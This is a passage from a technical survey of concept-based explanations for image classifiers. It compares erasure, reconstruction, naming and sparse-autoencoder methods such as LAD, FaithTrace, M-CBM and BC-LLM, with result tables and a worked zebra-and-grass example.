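The columns of *C* are the concept directions, *G* is *C*ᵀ*C*, and *G*⁺ is its pseudoinverse. The list *t* contains 0 for each erased concept and the original value for every other one. When these target values are compatible, *r* is the closest vector to *z* that meets them. The formula protects only concepts on the list, so erasing "stripes" can also remove "grass" if "grass" is not on the list.

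### Can the named concepts rebuild the output?

The first three tests examine one concept at a time and can't reveal that a list is missing something important. Kumar and Ahuja test the whole list by computing each class score from the concepts alone:

*ŷᵢ* = Σ *αᵢₖ* *cᵢₖ*, summed over the concepts *k*

Here *cᵢₖ* is the amount of concept *k* that the explanation assigns to the image for class *i*, and *αᵢₖ* is the concept's stated importance. If *ŷᵢ* is close to the real score for every class and many images, the list accounts for the output on those images. The names may still be wrong, as "pizza" and "violin" were earlier, and the list may include one feature in place of another that is correlated with it.

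Kumar and Ahuja fit no new weights, so a flexible fitting step can't make a bad explanation score well. An earlier measure, from a method called ConceptSHAP, trains a small network to turn concept amounts back into activations. In one version of Kumar and Ahuja's check, predictions under the ConceptSHAP measure matched the classifier's top class on 97.6 percent of images when the concepts and importances were random, but on only 9.0 percent when they came from the decision layer's own weights.

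### How well leading methods reproduce a classifier

Kumar and Ahuja put the existing measures into a common framework. Each measure converts activations into concepts, converts the concepts into an output, and compares that output with the classifier's. Deletion measures also remove something, which may mean painting image regions gray, filling them with invented content, or setting a concept to zero. Because nearly every new method came with its own measure, the published scores were not comparable.

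They then tested seven methods, with five concepts per class, on a ResNet-50 that they had fine-tuned on Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs. One method was a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that represents activations using a few features from a large learned set. The distance in the table is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

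| Method | Same top class (%) | Distance between probabilities | Rank correlation of classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.2 | 0.932 | 0.002 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3 | 0.882 | 0.005 |
| CRAFT | 90.6 | 0.878 | 0.068 |
| ICE | 98.9 | 0.628 | 0.093 |
| MCD | 99.4 | 0.426 | 0.145 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7 | 0.384 | 0.149 |
| SAE | 99.2 | 0.195 | 0.366 |

Five of the seven methods usually reproduce the classifier's top class, but none closely reproduces its full set of probabilities. For example, if the classifier gives "chair" 95 percent and the rebuilt output gives it 8 percent, with the rest spread thinly over the other classes, the top class is the same but the distance between the two sets of probabilities is 0.87.

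The low rank correlations matter less than they might seem to, because the order of a hundred unlikely classes counts as much as the order of the likely ones. But someone who wants to know why the classifier chose "zebra" over "horse" needs correct scores for both. Kumar and Ahuja point out that most of these methods learn a class's concepts only from images of that class, so the concepts describe other images poorly.

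They tested concepts that algorithms had found in the activations, not lists written by a language model. The problem probably applies to such lists too, since a language model usually writes a separate list for each class. Their test also covers only the final linear layer.

### Fixing the names before decomposing the activations

*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* introduces Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), which uses the 25 concepts per class that gpt-4o-mini proposes. LAD leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to rebuild its activations from those concepts. It arranges the activations in a table *A*, with a row for every location in every image and a column for every feature of the backbone, then approximates it as

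*A* ≈ *S W*ᵀ

*S* records how strongly each concept appears at each location, and *W* gives the pattern of activations that goes with each concept. Standard non-negative matrix factorization learns both *S* and *W*, with no negative entries, and a person then has to guess what each pattern means. LAD instead computes *S* with CLIP, keeps it fixed, and learns only *W*. To compute *S*, it draws a small red circle at one location at a time and uses CLIP to score the marked image against phrases such as "a photo of pointy ears".

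Suppose a location scores 1 for "pointy ears" and 0.5 for "green eyes", and the learned patterns are (3, 1) and (2, 2). The rebuilt activations are 1 × (3, 1) + 0.5 × (2, 2) = (4, 2).

For a new image, LAD keeps *W* but no longer uses CLIP's maps. It finds the non-negative amounts of each pattern that best rebuild the image's activations. This makes the explanation depend on the backbone, but each pattern's name still comes from the original maps. If CLIP's map for "pointy ears" mostly covered the surrounding fur, LAD has learned a fur pattern and named it "pointy ears". Deleting that pattern could lower the class score and appear to confirm that the classifier uses ears.

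The paper compares LAD with three methods whose concepts have no names. The insertion score measures how well the top concepts restore the prediction, and the deletion score measures how much removing them damages it. Higher scores are better for both.

| Method | ImageNet, insertion | ImageNet, deletion | Places365, deletion | Retinal images, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAD | 0.973 | 0.902 | 0.880 | 0.954 |
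| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 | 0.919 | 0.863 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 | 0.828 | 0.850 |
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 | 0.631 | 0.455 |

The classifiers were a ResNet-34 for 500 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 for 364 kinds of scene, and a DenseNet-121 for eye diseases. On deletion, LAD did worse than FACE for everyday objects and scenes but much better on retinal images, where disease often appears in small, distinct spots. Doubling LAD's list to 50 concepts per class raised its deletion score on ImageNet to 0.953.

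When the researchers let the method learn *S* as well, the deletion score on ImageNet fell from 0.902 to 0.507, although the rebuilt activations still gave the right top class. They conclude that language steers the method toward directions that matter to the classifier. This comparison doesn't show that the words have to be correct, because maps for unrelated words might have helped too. Testing such maps would be an important control, since random words did surprisingly well in the bottleneck experiments.

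Deletion scores can also rank methods differently from the test that Kumar and Ahuja propose. CRAFT beats ICE by a wide margin on deletion here, but ICE came closer to the classifier's probabilities in Kumar and Ahuja's comparison. The two studies used different classifiers and numbers of concepts, so the measure may not be the only cause of the difference.

LAD ranks the concepts in a single image by how much of the activations each one reconstructs, without using the decision layer's weights. A large background pattern could therefore rank high even if it doesn't affect the decision layer's output.

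### Finding the important features before naming them

In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto work in the opposite order. Their method, TEXTER, first finds the six features that contribute most to the predicted class. If the decision layer is linear and the baseline is zero, a feature's contribution is its activation times its weight. TEXTER then generates an image that strongly activates those six features and uses CLIP to find the closest match among 130 descriptions. GPT-3.5 writes 100 of these from the class name, and a vision-language model writes the other 30 from the photograph.

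The generated image is meant to leave out whatever the classifier didn't need. For a photo of a cat on cushions, an earlier method that matched words to the whole photo chose "cushions", while TEXTER chose "whisker spots".

The researchers checked whether the classifier still recognized the original class in the generated images. A ResNet-50 did so 92 percent of the time, but a vision transformer only 11 percent. The vision transformer's figure rose to 99 percent when the researchers selected features from an SAE instead of raw activations. For a ResNet-50 pretrained with DINO, however, the SAE lowered the figure from 79 to 48 percent.

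Their test of the descriptions is less independent. For the ResNet-50, CLIP's average similarity between the chosen descriptions and the generated images was 0.227 for TEXTER, 0.207 for the method that uses the whole photograph and 0.205 for random descriptions. But TEXTER had a built-in advantage because it had produced those images and picked the descriptions that CLIP matched to them.

### Ranking phrases by their effect on the score

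In May 2026 the same three researchers proposed FaithTrace, which uses directional derivatives, in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*. A classifier trained only on images has no activations for words, so they first fit a linear map *h* from its activations to CLIP's image vectors. For a phrase *t*, they take the direction that most quickly increases the match with the phrase's CLIP vector:

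*v*ₜ = gradient of cos(*h*(*z*), *t*) with respect to *z*

FaithTrace scales this direction to length 1, computes the derivative of the class score along it, and chooses the phrases with the highest derivatives. The table shows how often the top phrase had a negative derivative, meaning moving the activations toward the phrase would lower the predicted class's score. The test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

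| Classifier | Random phrase from the list | Closest to whole photograph | TEXTER | FaithTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.0% | 43.8% | 30.9% | 3.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 85.5% | 39.0% | 25.4% | 3.6% |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 35.4% | 29.9% | 2.3% |
| Vision transformer | 62.1% | 42.1% | 27.4% | 0.7% |
| DINO vision transformer | 78.7% | 48.7% | 62.5% | 4.2% |

FaithTrace's low rates mostly confirm that it selects what it is designed to select. TEXTER's rate on the last classifier is more informative because TEXTER chose its phrases by a different rule. In 62.5 percent of cases, its leading explanation pointed away from the class it was supposed to explain.

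The first column is the most relevant to concept graphs. A random phrase from a list written for the predicted class usually pointed in a direction that lowered that class's score. Most of the proposals could still be relevant. The formula removes whatever part of the phrase's vector the image already shares, so the direction represents what the phrase would add. If a photograph is already a clear example of its class, most additions might lower the score.

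The researchers also moved the activations by larger steps, from 1 to 32 percent of their length, and FaithTrace again did best. Its most useful examples involve the classifier's mistakes. When a classifier labeled a jay as a little blue heron, FaithTrace selected "wetland habitat", and most of the training photographs of that heron show wetlands.

### Erasing sets of concepts

Canizales and colleagues applied erasure to ResNet-18, VGG19 and CLIP itself, using photographs of ten kinds of objects and animals (RIVAL10) and satellite images (EuroSAT). They took their concepts from common words in image captions, so their results apply to the erasure test, not to a language model's choice of concepts.

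For each image, they searched for two kinds of minimal set: a sufficient set, which preserves the prediction when everything else in the vocabulary is erased, and a contrastive set, which changes the prediction when it is erased and the rest remains. Searching for sets helps when concepts are redundant. If either "bay" or "boat" is enough for the answer "ship", erasing one doesn't change the answer, but erasing both may.

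The researchers compared their own erasure formula with two others, LEACE and SPLiCE. LEACE makes the smallest change that prevents any linear classifier from detecting the concept, and it needs labeled examples. SPLiCE rewrites the activations as a sum of a few concept vectors, drops the vector for the concept being erased and adds up the rest. On VGG19, rewriting the activations often changed the prediction before the researchers erased a concept, so they stopped using SPLiCE on that network.

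For most of the behaviors studied, ten or fewer sets were enough to cover every image. But for cars that the ResNet-18 classified correctly, one search found an average of about 1,600 contrastive sets per image, so finding a concept in one of them means little.

The sufficient sets also depend on the assumption that restoring an erased concept never changes the prediction. When the researchers restored random concepts to such sets, the prediction stayed the same in 53 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the classifier and the class.

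"Fairy" and "coal" were among the most widely applicable explanations for CLIP's classification of farmland in satellite images. The researchers present such cases as evidence that the classifier relies on irrelevant concepts, but it seems more likely that the vector for "fairy" overlaps with something in the images.

### What CLIP adds and loses

LAD, TEXTER, FaithTrace and this erasure method all use CLIP to connect words with activations. The words and images already share a space only when CLIP is the classifier under test. A probe trained on labeled photographs doesn't need CLIP, and neither does Kumar and Ahuja's rebuilding test.

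Canizales and colleagues measured how much the connection to CLIP distorts activations. They mapped the activations into CLIP's space and back, and used a separate probe, trained on photographs, to measure the strength of the concept "horns".

| Classifier | Original activations | After the round trip | After erasing "horns" in CLIP's space |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| VGG19 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.28 |

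The round trip did more damage than the erasure for VGG19, whose 4,096 activations have to pass through a CLIP vector of only 512 numbers. In both networks, the probe still detected horns after the erasure, so the direction that CLIP associates with the word differs from the one the probe learned from pictures. An erasure test can therefore miss a concept that the classifier uses if it removes only part of that concept.

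### False alarms and misses

Correlated concepts can make a test overstate or understate how much the classifier uses a concept. If a direction for "wetland" also contains "long legs", some of the effect measured for "wetland" may come from the legs. But if the classifier can use the legs instead, removing the wetland may leave the prediction unchanged. It helps to measure the change in the class score as well as whether the predicted class changes.

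Erasure can also push activations outside their normal range, which is one of Kumar and Ahuja's objections to deletion tests. They cite work in which researchers altered a model's behavior on unusual inputs to hide its reliance on undesirable features. The danger is smaller just before a linear decision layer, because we know exactly how the layer responds to any input. But the altered activations may still not correspond to any possible photograph, in which case the size of the drop has no clear meaning.

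Generated concept images introduce a different error. Astolfi and colleagues used three image generators to make images of 41 concepts, including textures, materials and objects, and compared them with real images in four classifiers. The cosine between the direction learned from real images and the one learned from generated images averaged only 0.54 to 0.59, and ranged from 0.16 to 0.31 for "cast iron". The generated images also varied less than the real ones.

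The researchers then edited each concept out of photographs of a related class, for example by removing the grass around a golf ball. The concept's measured importance fell by 0.031 on average when the directions were learned from real images, and by 0.013 to 0.016 when they were learned from generated images. Relying on generated images therefore risks wrongly concluding that a classifier doesn't use a concept.

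Comparing a concept with random ones catches some cases where the concept only appears to matter. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* reports this comparison for EZPC, a method that rebuilds CLIP's class scores from the GPT-3 concepts of the label-free pipeline. Removing the ten concepts with the largest contributions changed the predicted class for 16.9 percent of 5,000 images, while removing ten random concepts changed it for 1.4 percent.

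Removing the ten largest contributions has to lower EZPC's rebuilt score more than removing ten others, because EZPC subtracts them from that same score. The difference therefore confirms the ranking, but it doesn't test whether the concepts have the right names. The leading concepts for one maple tree included "a golf course" and "a cemetery on the property".

### A procedure for auditing one concept

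Suppose a language model lists "wetland habitat" for the little blue heron, and we want to know whether a particular classifier uses it. The random control tests whether the effect is larger than expected by chance. A matched control is stricter because it compares "wetland habitat" with a concept that is about as common in heron photographs and about as easy to decode. "Blurred background" might be suitable.

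1. Collect real photographs with and without wetlands. Include herons and other birds in both groups in the same proportions, so that the probe can't succeed by detecting herons.
2. Train a probe on some of the photographs and test it on the rest. If it fails, stop and record the result as inconclusive.
3. Compute the directional derivative for the heron score. Then erase the probe's direction from new heron photographs and record the average drop in that score.
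4. Shuffle the wetland labels, train a new probe and repeat the erasure. Do this about 100 times to see how large a drop arises by chance.
5. Repeat the test with "blurred background", balancing the photographs in the same way. Check that both erasures move the activations by a similar distance and keep them within the range that real photographs produce.
6. If the direction comes from CLIP instead of a probe, also send the activations through CLIP's space and back without erasing anything. Measure the drop from that point.
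7. Edit the wetland out of some heron photographs and replace it with dry grass. As a control, replace it with a different wetland, much as the control regions in EA-CBM show how much any erased patch matters.

The table gives invented results for steps 3 to 5, as average drops in the heron score.

| Wetland habitat | Blurred background | Shuffled labels | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | the score depends on the wetland direction more than on a comparable one |
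| 2.4 | 2.3 | 0.1 | erasing any common feature of heron photographs may have this effect |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | no sign of use, though part of the concept may have survived the erasure |

The edited photographs can settle some of the remaining doubt. Suppose erasing the direction lowers the score by 2.4. If replacing the wetland with dry grass lowers the score no more than replacing it with another wetland, the direction probably represents something other than wetlands. If the dry grass lowers it much more, the classifier depends on the habitat in the picture, and "wetland habitat" belongs in its graph.

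## Should concepts come from the language model or from the vision model?

The audit for "wetland habitat" starts with a named concept and looks for it in the classifier. LVX and Language-Anchored Decomposition also start with names, since a language model writes their concepts before they use the backbone. The alternative is to extract recurring features from the backbone first and then name them. These features all come from the backbone, but their names may still be wrong.

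### How M-CBM builds a bottleneck from a trained classifier

De Santis and colleagues follow this second order in their mechanistic concept bottleneck model (M-CBM). They keep the backbone of a trained classifier and build a new bottleneck in four steps.

**Extracting features.** A sparse autoencoder (SAE) converts the activations *a* into a list of feature values *h*, then uses that list to rebuild the activations:

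*h* = ReLU(*E*(*a* − *m*) + *k*)

*â* = *Dh* + *m*

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, *E* and *D* are tables of weights, and *m* and *k* are constants. Each column of *D* is the direction in which one feature moves the activations. Training minimizes

‖*a* − *â*‖² + *λ* × (sum of the values in *h*)

The second term is a penalty that pushes most feature values to zero. For ImageNet, the SAE has 8,192 features for 2,048 activations, and about 39 are active in a typical photograph. The original decision layer kept 96.7 percent of its accuracy when it received the rebuilt activations. De Santis and colleagues then discard features that are almost never active and barely affect the output.

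To name a feature, GPT-4.1 receives ten images that strongly activate it, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't activate it. Half of the second group are chosen to resemble the first, to make fine differences easier to see. GPT-4.1 then writes a short description without using class names. Merging near-identical names left 278 concepts for birds, 73 for skin lesions and 2,648 for ImageNet.

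GPT-4.1 labels each concept as present or absent in about 1,000 images, 25 at a time. Half of these images activate the feature strongly, and the other half don't activate it at all. This labeling cost about $370 for ImageNet.

In the new classifier, a new concept layer first learns to predict GPT-4.1's labels from the backbone's activations. A new sparse decision layer then learns to predict the class from the concept scores.

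### M-CBM against language-model concepts

De Santis and colleagues compared M-CBM with earlier bottlenecks at an average of five contributing concepts per decision, which limits leakage. For VLG-CBM, they used their version without the labeling shortcut. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Classifier | Source of concepts | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original, without a bottleneck | none | 76.7 | 79.4 | 76.2 |
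| M-CBM | the classifier's backbone | 73.7 | 72.8 | 72.2 |
| VLG-CBM | a language model | 69.1 | 64.6 | too costly |
| label-free pipeline | a language model | 58.1 | 61.4 | 62.2 |

M-CBM's lead was smaller when decisions could use more concepts. Averaged over limits from 5 to 30 concepts per decision, its accuracy on birds was 74.2 percent, compared with 72.3 percent for VLG-CBM.

De Santis and colleagues also measured how well each bottleneck predicted its own concepts on test images. On birds, the average AUC was 90.0 percent for M-CBM and 62.0 percent for VLG-CBM, where 50 percent is chance. On skin lesions, it was 80.6 percent for M-CBM and 73.4 percent for VLG-CBM. The researchers attribute part of this gap to the non-visual concepts on the language model's list, such as "warm to the touch".

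The explanations also differed in quality. For one melanoma, VLG-CBM's leading concept was "cancer", which nearly restates the diagnosis, and a less important one was "pathological entity". M-CBM's explanation included irregular dark blotches and a "blue-white veil".

For a photograph of a bridegroom, the concept that contributed most to M-CBM's prediction was "bride in white wedding dress holding bouquet" (4.07), far more than a man's suit jacket (1.62). This is useful to know about the new classifier, because a description of a bridegroom's appearance would not include the bride.

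### How much of the advantage comes from the annotator?

The comparison changes several things at once. M-CBM uses GPT-4.1 to label images, while VLG-CBM uses the object detector Grounding DINO, which may be worse at recognizing medical concepts. The two systems also predict different concepts, and neither set of concepts has true labels, so a high AUC means only that the concept layer can reproduce its annotator's labels. M-CBM's test may also have been easier, because its labeled images either activate a feature strongly or don't activate it at all.

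De Santis and colleagues provide a partial check by replacing GPT-4.1 with the open model InternVL3.5 for both naming and labeling, while keeping the same SAE features. Values in the table are percentages, and the last column gives the best result among the bottlenecks with language-model concepts.

| Measure | M-CBM with GPT-4.1 | M-CBM with InternVL3.5 | Language-model concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
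| accuracy, birds | 73.7 | 71.4 | 69.1 |
| accuracy, skin lesions | 72.8 | 67.3 | 64.6 |
| accuracy, ImageNet | 72.2 | 56.8 | 62.2 |
| concept AUC, birds | 90.0 | 74.5 | 62.0 |
| concept AUC, skin lesions | 80.6 | 74.4 | 73.4 |

On ImageNet, M-CBM with InternVL3.5 did worse than the label-free pipeline, and on skin lesions it lost almost all of its advantage in concept prediction. InternVL3.5 produced more generic names, and many of them merged, leaving 1,768 ImageNet concepts instead of 2,648. Starting from the backbone's features therefore does not guarantee a better bottleneck.

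In the missing experiment, GPT-4.1 would label both M-CBM's concepts and a language model's list, using the same selection of images. Any remaining difference would come from the concepts.

GPT-4.1's labels are also far from perfect. They matched human labels for bird attributes 69.5 percent of the time, or 74.0 percent when the model labeled one image at a time. Some of the disagreement comes from mistakes in the human labels.

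### Is a classifier built from discovered features faithful to the original?

Like the label-free pipeline, M-CBM replaces the original decision layer, so the bride's large contribution doesn't establish that the original classifier relied on brides.

The SAE alone could provide a more direct explanation. If the original decision layer computes *w* · *a* + *b* for a class, replacing *a* with its rebuilt version gives

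class score = Σ *hⱼ* (*w* · *dⱼ*) + constant + *w* · (*a* − *â*)

Here *dⱼ* is the direction of feature *j*. The product *hⱼ* (*w* · *dⱼ*) is that feature's contribution to the original score, and the last term is the part the SAE fails to rebuild. This calculation uses the original weights and needs no new training. In Kumar and Ahuja's comparison of seven methods, an SAE came closest to the classifier's probabilities.

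De Santis and colleagues chose not to use the SAE's features directly as a bottleneck because "a concept name is only a hypothesis" about what a feature does. Training a new concept layer on labels makes its scores match their names better, but it can remove a dependence that the original classifier had.

The zebra example shows how this can happen. The original score is 1 × stripes + 2 × grass. Suppose stripes and grass always appear together in the SAE's training photographs. The SAE can represent them with two features, each with a value of 1, for a total of 2. It can also use one feature that points halfway between them, with a value of √2 (about 1.41). Both rebuild the activations perfectly, so the penalty favors the single feature, which has the smaller total.

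The images that activate this feature all show striped animals on grass, and a multimodal model might name the feature "black and white stripes". The feature contributes 3 to the original zebra score. That number is correct for these photographs, but the name is wrong, so the explanation attributes the combined effect of stripes and grass to stripes alone.

Suppose an annotator labels "black and white stripes" in a wider set of photographs, including zebras on bare ground. The new concept layer can then learn to detect stripes alone. Its score would match the name, but the explanation would no longer show that the original classifier uses grass.

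An experiment by De Santis and colleagues suggests that labels follow names more than features. They replaced 5 of the 25 reference images for a bird concept with images of a different concept. GPT-4.1 then wrongly marked the intended concept as present in 23.2 percent of images showing the other concept, compared with 19.8 percent of ordinary negatives, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers present this result as protection against misleading reference images. But it also means that if GPT-4.1 misnames a feature, its labels will probably teach the new concept layer the wrong concept.

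### Features that have no good name

Other systems use the SAE's features directly as the bottleneck. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) trained an SAE on CLIP's activations for a general collection of web images. Its system, DN-CBM, compares each feature's direction with CLIP's vectors for 20,000 common English words and names the feature after the closest word. It then trains a sparse classifier on the feature values for each new task.

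People looked at the images that most activated each feature and found many features consistent. Features whose closest word was a poor match tended to be less consistent. People could not identify a meaning for some features, and others were consistent but badly named.

The vocabulary explains some of these bad names, because DN-CBM always assigns the closest available word, even if no word is close. It named two features "bridge", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When Rao and colleagues added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary, each feature got the right name. When they removed "bridge" instead, the features became "prague" and "lisbon", two cities with a prominent bridge of the corresponding type.

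Concept names can be useless on specialized images. When De Santis and colleagues applied DN-CBM to a photograph of a great grey shrike, the leading concepts included "kramer" and "flea". For a melanoma, they were "magnesium" and "ted".

DN-CBM reached 79.5 percent accuracy on ImageNet, close to the 80.2 percent of an ordinary linear classifier on the same CLIP activations. But in De Santis and colleagues' tests, its accuracy was only 60.2 percent when limited to five contributing concepts. As with random words, thousands of features can produce high accuracy whether or not their names are right.

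An experiment on land and water birds gives better evidence that many of the names are useful. In the training images, the birds always appeared on matching backgrounds. Rao and colleagues limited DN-CBM to five concepts per class, then removed all concepts unrelated to birds. The table shows percent accuracy on test images with mismatched backgrounds.

| Concepts kept | Land birds on water | Water birds on land |
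|---|---|---|
| all | 71.3 | 57.5 |
| only those related to birds | 86.6 | 71.3 |
| only those unrelated to birds | 28.5 | 28.8 |

The sorting into bird concepts and other concepts must therefore have been largely correct, and the new classifier used both groups. Some names could still be imprecise, since a feature named "duck" would belong in the right group even if it responded to the shape of any water bird.

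### Names based on correlated evidence

A multimodal model that names a feature from its top images may name something that only appears alongside what the feature detects, such as the grass behind zebras. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) avoids this problem by starting from a blank white image, increasing one feature inside the vision encoder, and having the language model describe the result. The description may still include both grass and stripes if the feature itself combines them. The altered activations may also be unlike those of any real image, as in the erasure tests.

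A feature's most active location can also mislead, for the same reason that a heat map on the beak was weak evidence about "curved beak". In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) trace a feature's activity back to the patches that cause it. In one example, a feature that appeared to respond to an open mouth also depended on eyes and a nose, so "roaring face" was a better description. Inserting the patches found by their method restored the features' activity better than inserting the most active patches.

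### Links from features that occur together

*CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) extracts features from small patches of an image and derives links between them without a language model. CFM stands for concept foundation model and is unrelated to *Concept Flow Models*. The system uses a Matryoshka SAE, which must rebuild the activations from a small first group of features as well as from larger groups. The first group therefore tends to learn general concepts, and later features add detail.

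A feature *i* becomes the parent of feature *j* if *i* is usually active wherever *j* is. The strength of the link is

*Cᵢⱼ* = total activity of *j* in patches where *i* is also active / total activity of *j*

Suppose "turtle shell" is active in three patches with values of 2, 1 and 1, and "turtle" is active in the first two. The link then has a strength of (2 + 1)/4 = 0.75. Measuring links within patches avoids many accidental ones, such as a link between a cow and the field around it.

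The links also help with naming. A detailed feature may represent only what it adds to its parent, so CFM sums the two directions before looking for the closest phrase.

In a user study, more than half of the ratings described features as mostly or completely consistent, and participants considered most linked pairs mostly or fully related. A language model judging the direction of the links agreed with CFM on 79.8 percent of the consistent, related pairs. ImageNet accuracy was 78.9 percent, but Wittenmayer and colleagues acknowledge that the names still need improvement.

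These links reflect the vision model more closely than a language model's taxonomy does, because they come from the vision model's activations. But they show only which features occur together, not that "turtle" changes the effect of "turtle shell" on a class score.

### A concept graph without a vocabulary

*Beyond Heatmaps* (Hossain, Amirli and colleagues, 2026) builds its graph from image patches, without a vocabulary. Its system, G-CBM, cuts training images into overlapping patches and runs each one through a frozen backbone. Non-negative matrix factorization then finds between 6 and 16 recurring patterns, which become the nodes of the graph. A second network, a graph attention network, learns how much each node should draw on every other node before it predicts the class. Names such as "pigment-pattern-like" come later, as descriptions of example patches.

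With a ResNet-50 backbone, G-CBM had a higher AUC than the ordinary network on all four datasets. With MobileNet-V2, its AUC was lower on all four, and with DenseNet-201 the results were mixed. The most striking result was an AUC of 0.96 with an average of two active concepts per image, but that dataset has only 200 skin images, about 30 of them for testing.

Hossain and colleagues also compared removing nodes in order of estimated importance with removing them in random order. Confidence in the predicted class fell faster with the estimated order on every dataset. For the 200 skin images, confidence averaged 0.742 over the whole removal process, compared with 0.899 for random order. This is evidence that the ranking reflects what the new network uses.

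G-CBM's small number of nodes makes the explanation look simpler than the computation. A concept in an ordinary bottleneck passes on one number, while each G-CBM node passes on a full vector of backbone features, averaged over the patches that match its pattern. So a node described as "lesion-boundary-like" can also contain information about color, texture and anything else in those patches. The experiments don't test the links between nodes.

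### How coherent are discovered features?

Alshami and colleagues tested five bottlenecks that were trained without concept labels, including DN-CBM, CFM and MSAE, another system with a Matryoshka SAE. For each feature, they used another vision model to measure the similarity between the image regions that activate it. The regions were only weakly similar in all five systems, especially in datasets with small object parts. MSAE had the highest average similarity, but its features ranged from very consistent to completely inconsistent.

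Researchers call a feature polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Alshami and colleagues measured this in two ways. In the first, a vision-language model describes the regions that activate a feature, and more varied descriptions give a higher score. In the second, an algorithm checks whether the regions form visually separate groups.

CFM and MSAE were among the most polysemantic systems by the first measure and the least polysemantic by the second. In a user study, both measures correlated with people's judgments, the visual one somewhat more strongly.

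The visual measure might favor CFM, since it uses DINOv2 to measure similarity and CFM smooths its features with the related model DINO. But MSAE also did well, and the pattern was similar when Alshami and colleagues measured similarity with a version of CLIP instead. So the advantage of Matryoshka SAEs is probably real, though its size depends on the measure.

Neither measure tests whether a feature's assigned name is correct. A feature that responds only to suspension bridges would get an excellent score even if it were named "lisbon".

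### When to start from language

A language model's list is useful because people can read every entry before anyone examines the classifier, and because it can include concepts that experts consider important but the classifier ignores. Suppose a doctor expects a skin classifier to use the symmetry of a lesion. If the classifier's backbone doesn't encode symmetry, extracting features from it won't produce that concept. Someone has to propose "symmetry" and test for it, and a negative result could be the most important finding of the audit.

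Starting from features is better for finding concepts nobody expected. De Santis and colleagues cite work in which researchers extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. A list based on existing writing about chess might have missed those concepts.

The two orders can also undermine each other. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) extracts features from CLIP with an SAE and has a multimodal model name them. A language model then scores the names, and those with low scores are discarded. The prompt tells the language model to give high scores only to concepts that are visible, help separate the classes and are free of shortcuts such as the background. This filter can make a new classifier more sensible, but using it to explain an existing classifier would be a mistake. If that classifier identifies zebras by grass, the filter would delete the most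 important concept.

For an existing classifier, the best approach is to take concepts from both models and keep the two sets separate until after testing. The vision model's features show what is available to the decision layer, and the language model's list shows what people expect the classifier to use. Each concept needs the same test of whether it affects the original class score.

### Letting data correct the language model's proposals

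Some methods use a language model's list as a first guess and revise it based on how well it works. *Evolving Interpretable Visual Classifiers with Large Language Models* (Chiquier, Mall and Vondrick, 2024) starts with random attributes and hides the class names. CLIP scores the attributes on training images, and a language model receives several earlier lists in order of performance and writes a new one. The method keeps the new list if it classifies the images better.

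The method's accuracy averaged 50.1 percent on five groups of plants, animals and lichens, each with five or six species, compared with a near-chance 21.7 percent for attributes that GPT-3 wrote from the species' names. On one set of invented objects with meaningless names, the method reached 79.2 percent and GPT-3's attributes reached 20.6 percent. A language model can't know what an invented object looks like from its name, but feedback from images can guide it to a useful description.

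Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, add a statistical test. Their method, BC-LLM, keeps a short list of concepts and tries to replace them one at a time:

1. Remove one concept and randomly divide the training data in two.
2. Summarize the first part for the language model, which proposes replacements.
3. Have the language model label the images for each proposed concept.
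4. Use the second part to decide whether a replacement improves the predictions.

In the simplest version, which has one proposal at a time, the probability of accepting it is

the smaller of 1 and *P*(labels | new list) / *P*(labels | old list)

Both probabilities are for the labels in the second part of the data, given the labels in the first. If the new list makes these labels twice as probable, the method accepts the list. If it makes them half as probable, the method accepts it with probability 0.5, which allows the search to leave a list that is good but not the best. Because the language model hasn't seen the second part, the method can use that part to correct a poor proposal.

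Feng and colleagues tested BC-LLM on 37 families of birds without revealing that the labels were species. BC-LLM's average accuracy was 68.0 percent. Accuracy was 64.0 percent when the language model proposed concepts only once, from a summary of the data, and 55.5 percent with 370 concepts from the label-free project. A ResNet-50 with a retrained last layer reached 66.4 percent. The uncertainty ranges for BC-LLM and the ResNet overlap widely, so the result doesn't show that BC-LLM is better.

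BC-LLM also extended a hospital's model for predicting whether heart patients would be readmitted. Adding four concepts from doctors' notes raised AUC from 0.60 to 0.64. Four clinicians rated the relevance of BC-LLM's concepts at 2.5 out of 3 on average, while no other method scored above 2.1.

Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026) revise features in a similar way in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, using classification errors, how often each feature applies to each class, and how much worse the classifier performs without it. These tests still measure a feature's value to the new classifier.

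### Fitting the data is different from fitting the classifier

Feng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, BC-LLM finds the best concepts as the amount of data grows, even if the language model's initial proposals are poor. "Best" means the list that maximizes

the expected value of log *P*(*Y* | concepts)

*Y* is the correct label, so the theorem is about predicting species or readmissions. It doesn't cover the reasons for an existing classifier's predictions.

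A hypothetical dataset has 50 photographs of zebras and 50 of horses. Every zebra has stripes, but only 45 of the zebras and 5 of the horses stand on grass. A classifier computes 1 × stripes + 2 × grass and answers "zebra" if the result is above 1.5.

| Photographs | Number | Score | Correct label | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zebra on grass | 45 | 3 | zebra | zebra |
| zebra on bare ground | 5 | 1 | zebra | horse |
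| horse on grass | 5 | 2 | horse | zebra |
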